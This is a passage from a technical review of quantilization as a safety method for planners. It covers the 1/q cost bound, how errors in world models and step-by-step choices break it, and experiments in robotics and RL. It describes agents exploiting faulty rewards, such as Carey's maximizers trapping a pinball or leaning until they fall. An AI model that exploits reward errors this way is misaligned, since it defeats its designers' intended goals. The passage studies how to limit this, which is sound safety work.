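Drawing each step's action separately keeps the 1/q bound if the cost of a run is the sum of its steps' costs and each step's cost depends only on the action taken at that step. Each step's expected cost is then at most 1/q times what it would be under γ, so the same bound holds for the total. Taylor proved this for repeated games but warned that the assumption can be very dangerous.

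Her example is an AI system that buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each option a probability of 50%. A computer elsewhere records each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the resulting file as a program. If the trades happen to encode a hostile AI, the computer starts that AI.

No single trade does any harm, and even a system that spelled out the code on purpose would make each trade only twice as likely as under γ. But random trading produces any particular file with a probability of only 1 in 2^1,000,000. The system's expected cost can therefore be far more than twice that of random trading, which would be the limit if the costs of individual trades added up.

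Taylor didn't expect separate quantilization to produce such a file. If the system ranks each trade by that minute's profit, nothing pushes the trades towards a particular program. The danger is greater if the system ranks trades by the long-term effects a world model predicts, because every minute's ranking can then favour the same distant outcome. Taylor left open whether some weaker assumption about costs would permit separate draws and still rule out this case.

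### Checking the cap without a model

A planner can decide step by step and still keep the bound if it limits the probability of the whole run. Let π₀ be the reference policy, which describes how the operators choose in each situation, and let π be the planner's policy. Write h_t for everything that has happened before step t. The probability of a complete history is a product of two kinds of factors: the probability of each action, and the probability of each response from the world. The world responds in the same way to both policies, so its factors cancel:

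probability of the history under π / probability under π₀ = product over all steps of π(a_t | h_t)/π₀(a_t | h_t)

The planner has access to π, and the designers can estimate π₀ from records, so calculating this ratio doesn't require a world model. If the ratio is at most 1/q for every possible history, the expected cost of a run under π is at most 1/q times the expected cost under π₀.

The planner could therefore keep a running product and stop it from exceeding 1/q. Suppose the operators choose between a small and a large release with equal probability each week, and the planner always prefers the small one. Each week that the planner makes sure of the small release, the product doubles. If the limit is 10, the planner can do this for three weeks, which brings the product to 8 and leaves a factor of 1.25. Once it has used that, it must choose with the same probabilities as the operators.

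A quantilizer can also draw from the top fraction of whole sequences one step at a time. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) analyse this method in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* for language models that produce a text piece by piece. Suppose we want to draw from the texts that pass some test, keeping their relative probabilities under the base model. If q is the share of base probability on texts that pass, this is a q-quantilizer over whole texts. At each step, the generator multiplies the base probability of each possible next piece by the chance that the base model would go on from there to pass. If these chances are exact, the result is exactly the quantilizer, and the whole-text cap holds. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the cap on each step gives little information about the cap on the whole text, since a ratio of at most 2 at each of H steps can still produce a ratio of 2^H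 for the text.

Small errors in those chances can compound. In one of their examples, a text is a string of the letters a, b and c, all equally likely under the base model, and it passes if it contains no c. The correct procedure picks a and b half the time each. Suppose the estimator overestimates the chance for every partial text ending in a by 10%. The generator then picks a about 52.4% of the time, but it produces a string of 100 a's about 105 times as often as the cap allows, and the excess grows exponentially with length.

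The estimates in this example are inconsistent, because the value of a partial text doesn't match the average value of its continuations. Rohatgi and colleagues show that errors don't build up in this way if the estimates are the exact values for some other way of scoring finished texts. So if a quantilizer's step-by-step estimates amount to one consistent ranking of whole sequences, the cap holds even when that ranking is badly wrong about which sequences are good and the generator draws from the wrong top fraction.

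The proposed remedy for inconsistent estimates is to let the generator erase pieces at random and try again. A reservoir planner could do this while drafting a schedule, but it can't take back water it has already released.

### Limiting the time spent in each state

A cap on the whole history protects against harm in any pattern of actions, but it leaves the planner little freedom over a long run. In 2018 Vanessa Kosoy proposed a looser limit in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of sequential decisions in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Kosoy assumes that harm attaches to states, so the harm a policy causes depends only on how much time it spends in each state.

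The state occupancy μ_π(s) is the share of time that policy π spends in state s, with later steps counting for less. The designers assign each state a reward R(s) but leave out an unknown penalty P(s). The penalty is never negative, and its average over μ_π₀, the occupancy of the reference policy π₀, is at most 1. A policy π is quantilal if it maximizes the worst-case average of R − ηP over μ_π, considering every penalty that meets these conditions. The number η sets how much the penalty matters, and Kosoy suggests setting it to the average amount by which R overestimates the true reward under π₀.

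The adversary does best by putting the whole penalty on the state that π visits most often relative to π₀. The quantilal policy is therefore the one that maximizes:

Σ μ_π(s) × R(s) − η × exp(D∞(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀))

The last term contains the Rényi divergence of infinite order:

D∞(μ_π ‖ μ_π₀) = ln(max μ_π(s)/μ_π₀(s)), with the maximum over all states s that π visits

The exponential cancels the logarithm, so the deduction is η times the largest ratio of occupancies. If no state is more than ten times as common under π as under π₀, the deduction is at most 10η, the same bound as for a 0.1-quantilizer. If π visits a state that π₀ never visits, the ratio is infinite and the policy has no guarantee.

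With single actions, the best policy is a draw from the top fraction of a ranking. Kosoy's version for sequences can't be described this way, because the agent has to move between states and so can't divide its time among them however it likes. If later steps are discounted at a constant rate, some quantilal policy still depends only on the current state, but unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may need to choose actions at random.

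Finding such a policy isn't much harder than ordinary planning. Kosoy first showed that an algorithm can get as close as desired to a quantilal policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, then gave a polynomial-time algorithm for an exact solution. It solves a linear program, which maximizes a linear quantity under linear constraints. The unknowns are the shares of time φ(s, a) that the agent spends in state s taking action a, and the constraints are:

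1. The shares are never negative and add up to 1.
2. The time spent in each state matches the flow into it: Σ φ(s′, a) = (1 − λ) × ζ₀(s′) + λ × Σ p(s′ | s, a) × φ(s, a). The first sum is over a and the second over s and a. Here ζ₀(s′) is the probability of starting in s′, p(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ after taking action a in state s, and λ is the weight of each step relative to the one before.
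3. The agent spends no time in states that the reference policy never visits.
4. For every other state, the guaranteed value is at most the average reward minus η times the ratio of occupancies.

The assumption about states matters for Taylor's share trader because its penalty applies to a particular file, and the method covers that penalty only if the state records the whole file. There would then be up to 2^1,000,000 states, so even an algorithm polynomial in the number of states would take too long to run.

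### When the model is wrong about where actions lead

The transition probabilities p in the second constraint come from the world model, and Kosoy takes them as known. The formula includes a deduction for errors in the reward but nothing for errors in p. If p is wrong, the policy the algorithm finds stays within the limit in the model but can exceed it by any factor in the real world.

Suppose an agent takes one action and then stays in the resulting state. The reference policy takes action b 1% of the time and action a otherwise. The model predicts that a leads to a good state half the time and a neutral state otherwise, and that b always leads to the good state. The model is right about a, but b actually leads to a trap. The table shows how often each policy ends up in each state.

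| State | Reference policy, model | Always b, model | Reference policy, world | Always b, world |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50.5% | 100% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Neutral | 49.5% | 0% | 49.5% | 0% |
| Trap | 0% | 0% | 1% | 100% |

For a policy that always takes b, the largest ratio is 1/0.505, or about 2, in the model and 1/0.01, or 100, in the world. If the trap causes 100 units of harm, the reference policy's expected cost is 1. The designers would then expect always taking b to have an expected cost of at most about 2, but its actual expected cost is 100.

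Kosoy's formula would select this policy. If the good state is worth 1 and the others are worth 0, always taking b is the best choice in the model for any η below 0.505. At η = 0.1, the method guarantees a value of 0.80, but the agent gets 0, even though the designers scored every state correctly.

Measuring the reference policy's occupancy in the world doesn't repair the calculation. The designers would then see that operators end up in the trap 1% of the time. But the model still predicts that always taking b never leads there, so the largest ratio becomes 1/0.495, again about 2. The designers could notice the model's mistake in the records if operators had taken b often enough.

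In this example, a limit on actions would have worked. Always taking b makes that action 100 times as common as under the reference policy, which can be checked without predicting anything. But over several steps, limits on each state and action can also fail. Suppose again that the operators choose between a small and a large release with equal probability each week. The simulator wrongly predicts that the water level stays normal whatever they do. On the real river, ten small releases in a row overfill the reservoir and a bank gives way.

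A policy of ten small releases looks safe in the simulator because it spends all its time at the normal level, as the operators do, and takes the small release only twice as often. On the real river, the policy breaches the riverbank every time, while the operators do so once in 1,024 runs of ten weeks. If the designers added the past ten releases to the state, they would see this ratio of 1,024 even with the faulty simulator. Capping it would then amount to capping the ratio on whole histories, which leaves the planner less freedom.

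If harm in any state is at most M, a policy's expected cost in the world satisfies:

expected cost ≤ (largest predicted ratio × base cost) + M × (share of time that the model assigns to the wrong states)

Here the predicted ratio compares the model's occupancy for the new policy with the reference policy's real occupancy. The second term does not get smaller when harm is rare under the reference policy. In the trap example, the model assigns all of the new policy's time to the wrong states, so the second term is 100 and the formula gives no guarantee. Prediction errors can also grow along a run, because each prediction starts from the state predicted at the previous step, which may be wrong.

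### Measuring occupancy from runs

Researchers often estimate occupancy by running a policy instead of calculating it from transition probabilities. *Correlated Proxies* trains a second network, a discriminator, to tell whether states and actions came from the new policy or the base policy. The discriminator's confidence is used to estimate the ratio between the two occupancies. The method penalizes the average ratio, whereas Kosoy's penalizes the largest.

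In the paper's experiments, which included traffic control and blood glucose regulation, penalizing differences in occupancy gave higher true reward than penalizing differences in actions. In some environments, the researchers found it hard to set an action penalty that prevented exploitation of a faulty reward and still allowed real improvement. A limit on actions treats all unusual choices alike, even though some hardly change where the system ends up and others change it completely.

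Where the runs take place determines whether such an estimate supports a bound in the world. Runs in a simulator measure the simulator's occupancy, so always taking b would still appear to give a ratio of 2. Runs in the world measure the right quantity, but the discriminator gets no data on the trap until the agent visits it.

The estimate also has its own errors. The methods in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* depend on an accurate estimate of occupancy, and the paper's analysis assumes that the discriminator can represent the true ratio. The paper suggests considering only states that the reference policy visits, or clipping the ratio during training. Clipping keeps training stable, but it removes the difference between a ratio just above the ceiling and one of 1,000, and a cost bound depends on that difference.

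Even a correct measurement may not distinguish harm from progress. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) tested this in small grid worlds with faulty rewards. In each world, the researchers trained a safe policy, a policy that exploited the faulty reward and a policy that maximized the true reward. They estimated each policy's occupancy from 1,000 runs and found that, in many cases, no penalty weight would rank the third policy above the other two.

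The penalty has to be heavy enough to cancel the exploiting policy's higher observed reward, but light enough that the better policy still scores higher than the safe one. No weight can do both if the exploiting policy and the better policy move about equally far from the safe policy's usual states.

### Ranking imagined rollouts

A planner with a world model often uses rollouts, which are simulated runs of what might happen over many steps. Whether the expected-cost bound still holds depends on what the planner does with the best rollouts.

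Suppose the planner draws complete schedules from γ, simulates each one, ranks them by the results, picks one at random from the top tenth, and carries it out without changes. This is an ordinary 0.1-quantilizer whose actions are schedules, so the cap on expected cost holds however unrealistic the rollouts are. The base cost must be the expected cost of following a fixed schedule drawn from γ, which may be higher than the cost when operators respond to the river as they go.

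If the planner draws a new schedule every week and carries out only the first release, it makes a separate choice each week, and the factors in the cost bound multiply.

The planner can also break the cap, even with a perfect simulator, if it imitates the best rollouts. It simulates many seasons under the operators' policy, keeps the top tenth, and calculates how often each release follows each situation in them. During the real season, it chooses releases with those frequencies.

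Suppose the goal is to meet an annual power target. In nine years out of ten, the spring is wet and the operators meet the target whatever they do. After a dry spring, they can meet it only through a drastic release that does 100 units of harm, and they make such a release in 1% of dry years. Their expected cost is 0.1 × 0.01 × 100 = 0.1, so a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost should be at most 1.

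All the seasons that meet the target have the same score, so the planner keeps a random selection of them. Only about one in 900 of those includes a drastic release, because nearly all of them have a wet spring. But every season that meets the target with a dry spring includes a drastic release, so when a real spring is dry, the planner has no other example to follow and makes the release every time. This happens in one year out of ten, so the expected cost is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which is a hundred times the base cost and ten times the limit.

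The selected rollouts satisfy the cap, since a drastic release is hardly more common among them than under γ. Most of them succeeded because of the weather, which the planner cannot reproduce by copying their releases.

*You Can't Count on Luck* (2022) identifies the same flaw in methods that learn to act by imitating runs with good outcomes. In its simplest example, one action always gives a reward of 1 and two others are gambles. An agent that imitates the high-reward runs learns to gamble, even with unlimited data, because those runs include gambles that happened to win. The paper shows that such methods can reliably reach only goals that don't depend on chance in the environment.

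If the environment is deterministic, copying the best rollouts step by step gives the same result as drawing one of them and carrying it out, so the cap holds. The procedure that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse is therefore exact for a language model with correct values, because the text depends only on the tokens the model samples.

The reservoir planner can avoid the problem by ranking policies instead of seasons. It draws policies from γ, simulates each one under many different springs, and ranks them by average results. Policies that make a drastic release after a dry spring have a probability of 1% under γ. They meet the target every year, so they rank first, but a 0.1-quantilizer picks one of them at most 10% of the time. The expected cost is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1, exactly the limit, and it would be no higher if the simulated weather were wrong.

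## What happens when plans are chosen with imperfect models in experiments?

No published experiment appears to have measured a quantilizer's real cost against the 1/q bound when its actions were ranked using a flawed world model. Researchers have tested other planners with flawed world models, and quantilizers with a wrong reward instead of wrong predictions.

Most of the recent tests of world models come from robotics. Jia and colleagues compared predicted with actual outcomes on simulated tasks. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tests whether a model ranked plans correctly by carrying out the plans that a planner had considered. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) uses a world model to choose among actions that a robot policy proposed. *World Action Planner* (Zhang, Huang and Du, 2026) describes a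 system that generates its own plans and corrects them based on predicted results.

The table shows what was wrong in each main experiment and how much the agent could increase a choice's probability relative to the base distribution.

| Experiment | What was wrong | Probability cap |
|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, choice among n recorded plans | World model | n |
| Zhang and Li | World model, and on some tasks the score | None |
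| Alrasheed and colleagues | World model | 8 at each step |
| Zhang and colleagues | World model | None |
| Mishra and colleagues | World model | None |
| *Goodhart in the Planner*, best of n actions | Reward | n at each step |
| Carey | Reward | About 1/q |
| *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* | Reward | 1 divided by the share of states that qualify |

### Choosing from a fixed set of plans

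Jia and colleagues came closest to testing the bound in an experiment that kept the set of plans fixed and changed only how many the model could choose from. They used 168 tasks from Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks. For each task, the plans were 30 stretches of recorded demonstrations that began and ended with the arm in roughly the right place. The researchers carried out all 30, so they knew which ones worked. They then drew n of the plans at random, and the world model picked the one with the smallest predicted distance from the goal.

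Each plan is in the subset with probability n/30, so this procedure is at most n times as likely to choose it as a uniform draw is. The same limit applies to choosing the best of n draws.

Plans chosen using the models' predictions did hardly better than random ones. Choosing from all 30 plans solved 50% of the tasks with one released world model (DINO-WM) and 52% with another (JEPA-WM), while a random plan solved 45%. At least one of the 30 plans worked in 95% of the tasks. Applying the same distance measure to the actual outcomes picked a working plan in 80% of the tasks, so most of the shortfall came from errors in the predictions.

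On PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, the model was much better at selecting working plans. Using it to choose from 900 plans solved 69% of the tasks, and the most any choice could have solved was 73%, because the other tasks had no working plan among the 900.

These results can't test the cost bound, because failure is too common. If a failed task has a cost of 1, a random Metaworld plan has an expected cost of 0.55. The limit at n = 2 is 1.1, but no agent's expected cost can exceed 1. The results suggest that the model's errors were far from the worst case, in which choosing among all 30 plans would have failed almost every time. Instead, the failure rate fell from 55% with random plans to 50%. On the tasks where DINO-WM ranked the plans worst, it rose from 58% to 68%.

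### Searching harder

Planners with learned world models rarely choose from a fixed set of plans. Many use the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and refits the sampling distribution, as Tian and colleagues did in their two-room task. The method has no useful probability cap, because later rounds can concentrate on plans that the first round would almost never have produced.

When Jia and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidates per round, the predicted distance from the goal fell on 108 of 112 Metaworld tasks. The change in predicted distance had almost no correlation with the change in actual distance (−0.10 for DINO-WM and −0.02 for JEPA-WM). Successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM and rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, though the rise could easily be due to chance. On PushT, the correlations were 0.51 for DINO-WM and 0.24 for JEPA-WM, and successes rose with both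 models.

DINO-WM's top-ranked plan failed on 68 of the Metaworld tasks. In all 68, the arm and object ended further from the goal than the model had predicted, typically by a factor of 2.3.

Metaworld and PushT differ in many ways besides model accuracy, so the researchers also made the model's predictions worse by storing its parameters with fewer and fewer bits, while keeping the PushT tasks and the planner fixed. They compared a planner that started its search from recorded demonstrations with a method that used no model and carried out the average of the 30 nearest demonstrations. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 96.

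| Precision of the world model | Search with DINO-WM | Search with JEPA-WM | Average of demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 86 | 85 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 57 | 85 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 44 | 86 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 6 | 67 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 0 | 1 | 53 |

An accurate model gave the planner more than 30 extra successes, but with a very bad model it lost nearly all of them. A quantilizer with a useless ranking would succeed as often as plans drawn from its base distribution, or less often if the ranking favoured bad plans.

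Averaging demonstrations isn't quantilization, since the average may be a plan that nobody carried out. In another task, an agent has to get through a door in a wall. The demonstrations pass through the door at different times, and their average solved 3 of 64 tasks, while a search that started from the demonstrations solved 59.

Zhang and Li asked how much the model's final choice matters once a search has finished. They gave planners a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates) or a large one (30 rounds of 300), then carried out every candidate in the last round. On a maze task with JEPA-WM, the results were:

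| Search | Some final candidate succeeds | Top-ranked candidate succeeds | Random final candidate succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90.3% | 56.2% | 34.0% |
| Large | 91.7% | 75.7% | 76.9% |

After the large search, a random draw from the last round did as well as the candidate the model ranked highest. A designer could therefore randomize the last step with almost no loss in performance, but this wouldn't make the planner a quantilizer, because the earlier rounds have already moved the candidates away from their starting distribution.

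A quantilizer ranks draws from a base distribution, so the model's accuracy on recorded actions matters more to it than accuracy on actions found by search. Zhang and Li measured both on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 is the average for a random pick. With JEPA-WM, recorded actions scored 0.31 on the maze, 0.27 on PushT and 0.05 on the wall task, while the final candidates of a small search scored 0.61, 0.58 and 0.38. The model ranked recorded actions better than searched ones on these three tasks, which is encouraging for quantilizers. But on a Metaworld task, recorded actions scored 1.99, much worse than random. The recorded actions included a successful sequence in 26% of the episodes, but the model never ranked one first.

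False predictions explain only some of these errors. Replacing predicted outcomes with actual ones cut the final candidates' score from 0.61 to 0.06 on the maze, but only from 0.58 to 0.53 on PushT, so the main fault on PushT was the measure of distance from the goal. Alrasheed and colleagues found a similar fault when planning five steps ahead with a perfect simulator. Success fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away, because closeness to a distant target is a poor measure of progress.

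In *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), extra planning changed the result in only one of eight scenes. In that scene, 4 rounds of plan updates gave a predicted cost of 19.7 and succeeded, while 8 or 12 rounds gave a lower predicted cost of 10.3 but failed.

Results from offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from recorded data alone, are also mixed. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares each plan's predicted return with the return the agent received. All the planners overestimated the return, by 2.05 to 2.19 when planning 10 steps ahead and by 2.41 to 2.56 at 30 steps. A planner that combined gradients with sampling did not overestimate it more than planners that only sampled. The paper attributes the overestimates to a value estimate that leans towards the better outcomes in the data, an error that would hardly affect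 the ranking of the plans if they all shared it.

### Choosing among a policy's own proposals

A world model can also rank actions that an existing policy proposes, much as a quantilizer ranks draws from γ. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this with π₀, a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. At each step, π₀ proposed eight action sequences, and the world model predicted where each would lead. The robot carried out the first step of the sequence whose predicted outcome was closest to the target. Success across 16 tasks rose from 65% to 77%, and the success rate didn't fall on any task.

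The gain depended on good predictions. Ranking the same proposals with an untrained world model did worse than using π₀ alone. On the seven tasks with room for improvement, ranking with the trained model achieved 82% of the gain from ranking with the simulator itself. Success peaked at 16 proposals. The targets were images from an expert's run of the same episode, which made the test easier.

At each step, this method can make a choice at most 8 times as likely as it was under π₀, but the caps multiply because it chooses again at every step. Expert demonstrations of these tasks take 16 to 53 steps. Even a 16-step run can therefore become up to 8¹⁶ (about 280 trillion) times as likely as it was under π₀.

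*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) reports a similar gain for an agent that plays games. The agent won 56.9% of the time when it took the candidate action that most samples agreed on, 66.4% when it chose by predicted consequences, and 70.4% when it chose by true consequences. The learned predictions therefore gave about 70% of the gain that true consequences gave.

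Choosing among proposals works badly if hardly any of them are good. Zhang and colleagues tested robots on tasks unlike those in their training data. Their planner uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text, and works in three stages:

1. The vision-language model proposes a movement.
2. A world model generates a video of the result, and the vision-language model corrects the movement if the video shows a problem, such as a collision.
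3. The world model imagines the results of several similar movements, and the vision-language model picks the best one.

The table compares its success rates with those of three alternatives. GPC-Rank uses the same world model and evaluator to rank proposals from a policy, here π₀.₅.

| Method | Combinations of known tasks | New layouts | New tasks | New tasks, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ alone | 9.6% | 1.7% | 10.0% | 0% |
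| GPC-Rank | 12.0% | 2.7% | 8.0% | 0% |
| The same planner without a world model | 42.0% | 37.7% | 40.0% | 10.0% |
| The full planner | 72.0% | 82.0% | 78.0% | 65.0% |

The full planner has no probability cap. A cap would limit good outcomes as well as bad ones. If a base policy succeeds 1.7% of the time, a q-quantilizer that draws whole runs from it succeeds at most 1.7%/q of the time. To match the planner's 82% success rate on new layouts, the quantilizer would need a q of about 0.02 or less and a perfect ranking of runs.

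Comparing the last two rows gives the clearest evidence that an imperfect world model can help. The real robot's model had trained on only ten attempts at the new task, all failures, yet it raised success from 10% to 65%, or from 4 to 26 successes in 40 trials (20 on each of two tasks).

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper limit on how much worse the chosen action can be than the best one. Part of the limit is proportional to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of candidates the planner considers and d is the number of dimensions in the goal. If d is 3, considering eight times as many candidates halves this part. Errors in the world model and the evaluator add separate terms that don't depend on N. Once these terms dominate, considering more candidates barely lowers the limit.

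### Is planning within a learned prior a form of quantilization?

Mishra and colleagues studied the same problem in 2017, using a simulated two-jointed arm that had to reach a target or push an object to a target. They trained several world models on recordings of the arm making smooth, random movements. For each of 100 random targets, an optimizer searched for the actions with the highest predicted reward, and the arm carried them out without further correction.

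The optimizer found plans with similar predicted rewards under every model. With the simpler models, the arm did much worse than predicted. On the pushing task, these models predicted that the object would move without being touched, or that the arm would pass through it. The actions were sharp and jerky, unlike anything in the training data.

To fix this, the researchers used a "latent action prior", a network that turns a short code into ten steps of action, so that the optimizer could search over codes instead of actions. The movements were then smooth, like those in the recordings, and the arm's actual performance closely matched the prediction. Even without the prior, the researchers' world model did better than the simpler ones, so the prior doesn't explain all of the improvement.

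Carey describes this method as a rediscovery of quantilization, and both do keep a planner close to a known distribution of actions. But this method has no probability cap, so the optimizer can choose the same plan every time, even if that plan is greatly overestimated.

The optimizer can choose codes that are very unlikely under the prior, because the objective doesn't penalize them. Each code consists of eight numbers that follow a standard normal distribution under the prior, so a random code is more than 6 units from the centre only about once in 57,000 draws. But the optimizer took only about a hundred small steps, so it probably stayed among fairly ordinary codes.

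A designer could turn the method into a 0.1-quantilizer by drawing 1,000 complete sets of codes at random, ranking the resulting plans with the world model and carrying out a random one from the best 100. The cap on expected cost would then hold relative to the learned prior. For safety, the prior would also have to describe actions that people trust, and random arm movements are a doubtful choice outside a simulator.

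A prior fitted to the model's training data keeps the planner where predictions tend to be accurate, while a cap limits the damage when they aren't. *Skill-JEPA* (2026), which also gives its planner a learned prior over actions, proves a bound that connects the two. The model's average error on the first candidates the planner draws is at most its error on the training data plus a penalty for any mismatch between the candidate and training distributions. The bound no longer applies directly once the planner refits its distribution to the best candidates. If the planner instead quantilized the first candidates, the model's average error on the chosen plan would be at most 1/q times that bound, by the same argument as for cost.

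### Capped choices with a wrong reward

A cap doesn't guarantee that choosing by score beats a random draw. *Goodhart in the Planner* tested planning with a perfect simulator and a reward learned from people's or programs' judgements of which of two runs was better. When the reward was learned from 500 simulated judgements, choosing the highest-scoring of 16 noisy actions gave a worse result than taking one at random.

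Accuracy on held-out judgements was a poor predictor of such failures. In one task a robot had to open a drawer, and a policy that imitated demonstrations succeeded in all 10 runs. One of the researchers judged 300 pairs of runs and agreed with the true ranking in 97.6% of the pairs they could decide. A weaker search using a reward learned from these judgements opened the drawer in all 20 runs, but a stronger search never opened it. The effect persisted when the researchers replaced the simulator with a learned world model.

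Carey's 2019 experiments remain the main test of quantilizers on human demonstrations. He gave agents a misleading reward in three simulated tasks:

| Task | Demonstrations | Reward given to the agent | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | Position further to the right | Reaching the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Leaning forward | Staying up and moving forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score, minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers |

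For each task, he trained a network to imitate the fraction q of demonstrations that scored highest on the misleading reward. He compared it with a network that imitated all the demonstrations and with an agent that learned to maximize the misleading reward.

The quantilizers got a higher true reward than the maximizers in all three tasks. In the first task, the maximizers stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish. In the second, they leaned forward until they fell over, and in the third, they kept the pinball trapped between the bumpers.

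The quantilizers compared less favourably with plain imitation. On Hopper, a 0.01-quantilizer did much better than imitation, but quantilizers with a larger q did barely better. On Mountain Car and Video Pinball, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of their advantage over the maximizers in those two tasks must therefore have come from copying people, not from selecting the better demonstrations.

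A shortage of data may explain some of this, since the top 1% contains only about 38 demonstrations for Hopper, 9 for Mountain Car and 4 for Video Pinball. The paper's text gives a range of q from 0.125 to 0.5, but its results include 0.1 and 0.01.

The results also didn't follow the theory. Video Pinball was the only task in which the misleading reward omitted only losses, as Carey's guarantee for quantilizers requires, yet quantilization did best on Hopper. This may be partly because Carey's networks only approximated a true quantilizer. He plots each agent's hidden loss but doesn't compare it with the limit k/q. He ranked the demonstrations by rewards they had already earned, so the experiments don't test the effect of errors in a world model.

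### Quantilizing when some rewards are false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* gives a theorem about the true reward of a simpler kind of quantilizer. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and in some states the agent observes a false reward. The agent explores until it has visited every state, then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays.

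The theorem makes strong assumptions. It assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other and can stay in any state. It also assumes that high rewards are common, meaning that for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ, and that at most a fraction p of the states have false rewards.

The guarantee then follows in three steps:

1. At least a share 1 − δ of the states have a true reward of δ or more.
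2. In the worst case, every state with a false reward looks good and is worth nothing. The chance of picking one is at most p/(1 − δ).
3. The average true reward is therefore at least δ × (1 − p/(1 − δ)), which is highest when δ = 1 − √p. It then equals (1 − √p)².

If one state in a thousand has a false reward, the agent is guaranteed about 0.94 out of a possible 1. Its threshold is 0.968, so it draws from at least 3.2% of the states. The usual cap then limits its chance of picking a state with a false reward to 0.001/0.032, or about 3%. If such a state had the highest observed reward, a maximizer would pick it every time.

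The paper also reports a simulation on a grid with 25 positions. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. There were one, two or four goal tiles, each with a true reward of 0.9, and empty tiles gave 0.1. The maximizer was Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The table shows average true reward over 100 runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | 1 goal tile | 2 goal tiles | 4 goal tiles |
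|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilizer, δ = 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

The quantilizers did better than Q-learning in every case, by a wide margin when there were several goal tiles. Their results varied a lot between runs because an agent that settles on the false tile stays there.

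For 25 states and one false reward, the theorem's formula gives a guarantee of 0.64 at δ = 0.8. The simulated agent fell short of this with one or two goal tiles. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because most tiles had a low reward and the third assumption was false. The result of 0.05 is still surprisingly low, since an even draw between one goal tile and the false tile would average 0.45. The simulated agent therefore can't have been choosing evenly between them.

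### What a direct test would measure

The 1/q bound is a theorem, so an experiment can't refute it where its conditions hold. An experiment could measure how close a real model's errors bring the expected cost to the bound, and test whether a practical system satisfies the conditions.

The harm would have to be rare under the base distribution, unlike failure in the Metaworld tasks. Suppose researchers draw 10,000 whole plans from a base policy, run each one in an accurate simulator and find that 10 do damage. A learned world model then ranks all 10,000. If three of the harmful plans are in the top 1,000, a 0.1-quantilizer does damage 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the base policy and the quantilizer's bound of 1%. The same ranking gives the rate of damage for every other q without further runs. Running that many plans is feasible, since Jia and colleagues carried out 115,200 for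 one part of their study.

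## Can better handling of model error strengthen the guarantee?

Designers can respond to a world model's errors by testing the model, combining several models, rejecting plans that fail a safety check, or raising q. Only the safety check and raising q change the bound on expected cost, and the safety check can loosen the bound as well as tighten it.

### Testing the model on fresh draws

Testing the model on plans drawn from γ measures the error rate that the 1/q factor multiplies. Suppose the designers draw 3,000 plans from γ, carry them out and find that the model misjudged none. With 95% confidence, the model misjudges at most one draw in 1,000, so a 0.1-quantilizer picks a misjudged plan at most 1% of the time.

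The designers learn almost nothing about a maximizer from this test. They could check 9,999 of the 10,000 reservoir schedules, and a maximizer would still choose the remaining one if the model overrated it enough.

Developers of language models are well placed to run such tests. As Huang and colleagues point out, it is already standard to train the scoring model on responses drawn from the base model, so training can reduce its average error on those responses. A planner that searches beyond the base distribution uses the scoring model on outputs for which nobody has measured its error.

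The test plans have to be fresh. If the designers retrain the model on them, the old result no longer applies. Choosing among models also weakens the test. If the designers try 20 models on the same 3,000 plans and keep one that made no mistakes, they can only conclude that it misjudges at most about two draws in 1,000, which doubles the quantilizer's limit to 2%.

Testing doesn't change the cost bound, but it gives the designers a figure for η, the average overestimate, which they need to guarantee a benefit. It can also reveal a flaw they can fix. For example, 3,000 draws would have only about a 0.2% chance of failing to expose the faulty reservoir simulator.

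### Scoring each plan by its worst prediction

If the designers have several models, they can score each plan by the lowest utility that any of them predicts. The cost bound stays the same, because it holds for any ranking. The benefit can improve, because a plan is overrated only if every model overrates it:

overestimate of the lowest score = lowest of the models' overestimates

Suppose a second reservoir simulator includes riverbanks but misses five of the twenty harmful schedules, and a fault in its turbine equations makes it overrate 40 harmless ones. If every overestimate is 100, the average overestimate η is 0.2 for the original simulator and 0.45 for the second. If each schedule gets the lower of its two scores, only the five schedules that both simulators overrate are still scored too high, and η is 0.05. At q = 0.1, the deduction η/q is then 0.5, compared with 2 for the original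 simulator alone.

Another method is to average the models' predictions. The table compares the two methods at q = 0.001, assuming true utility has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under γ. In the middle column, each model has independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. In the last column, each model overrates a different 0.1% of plans by 10 and predicts the rest correctly.

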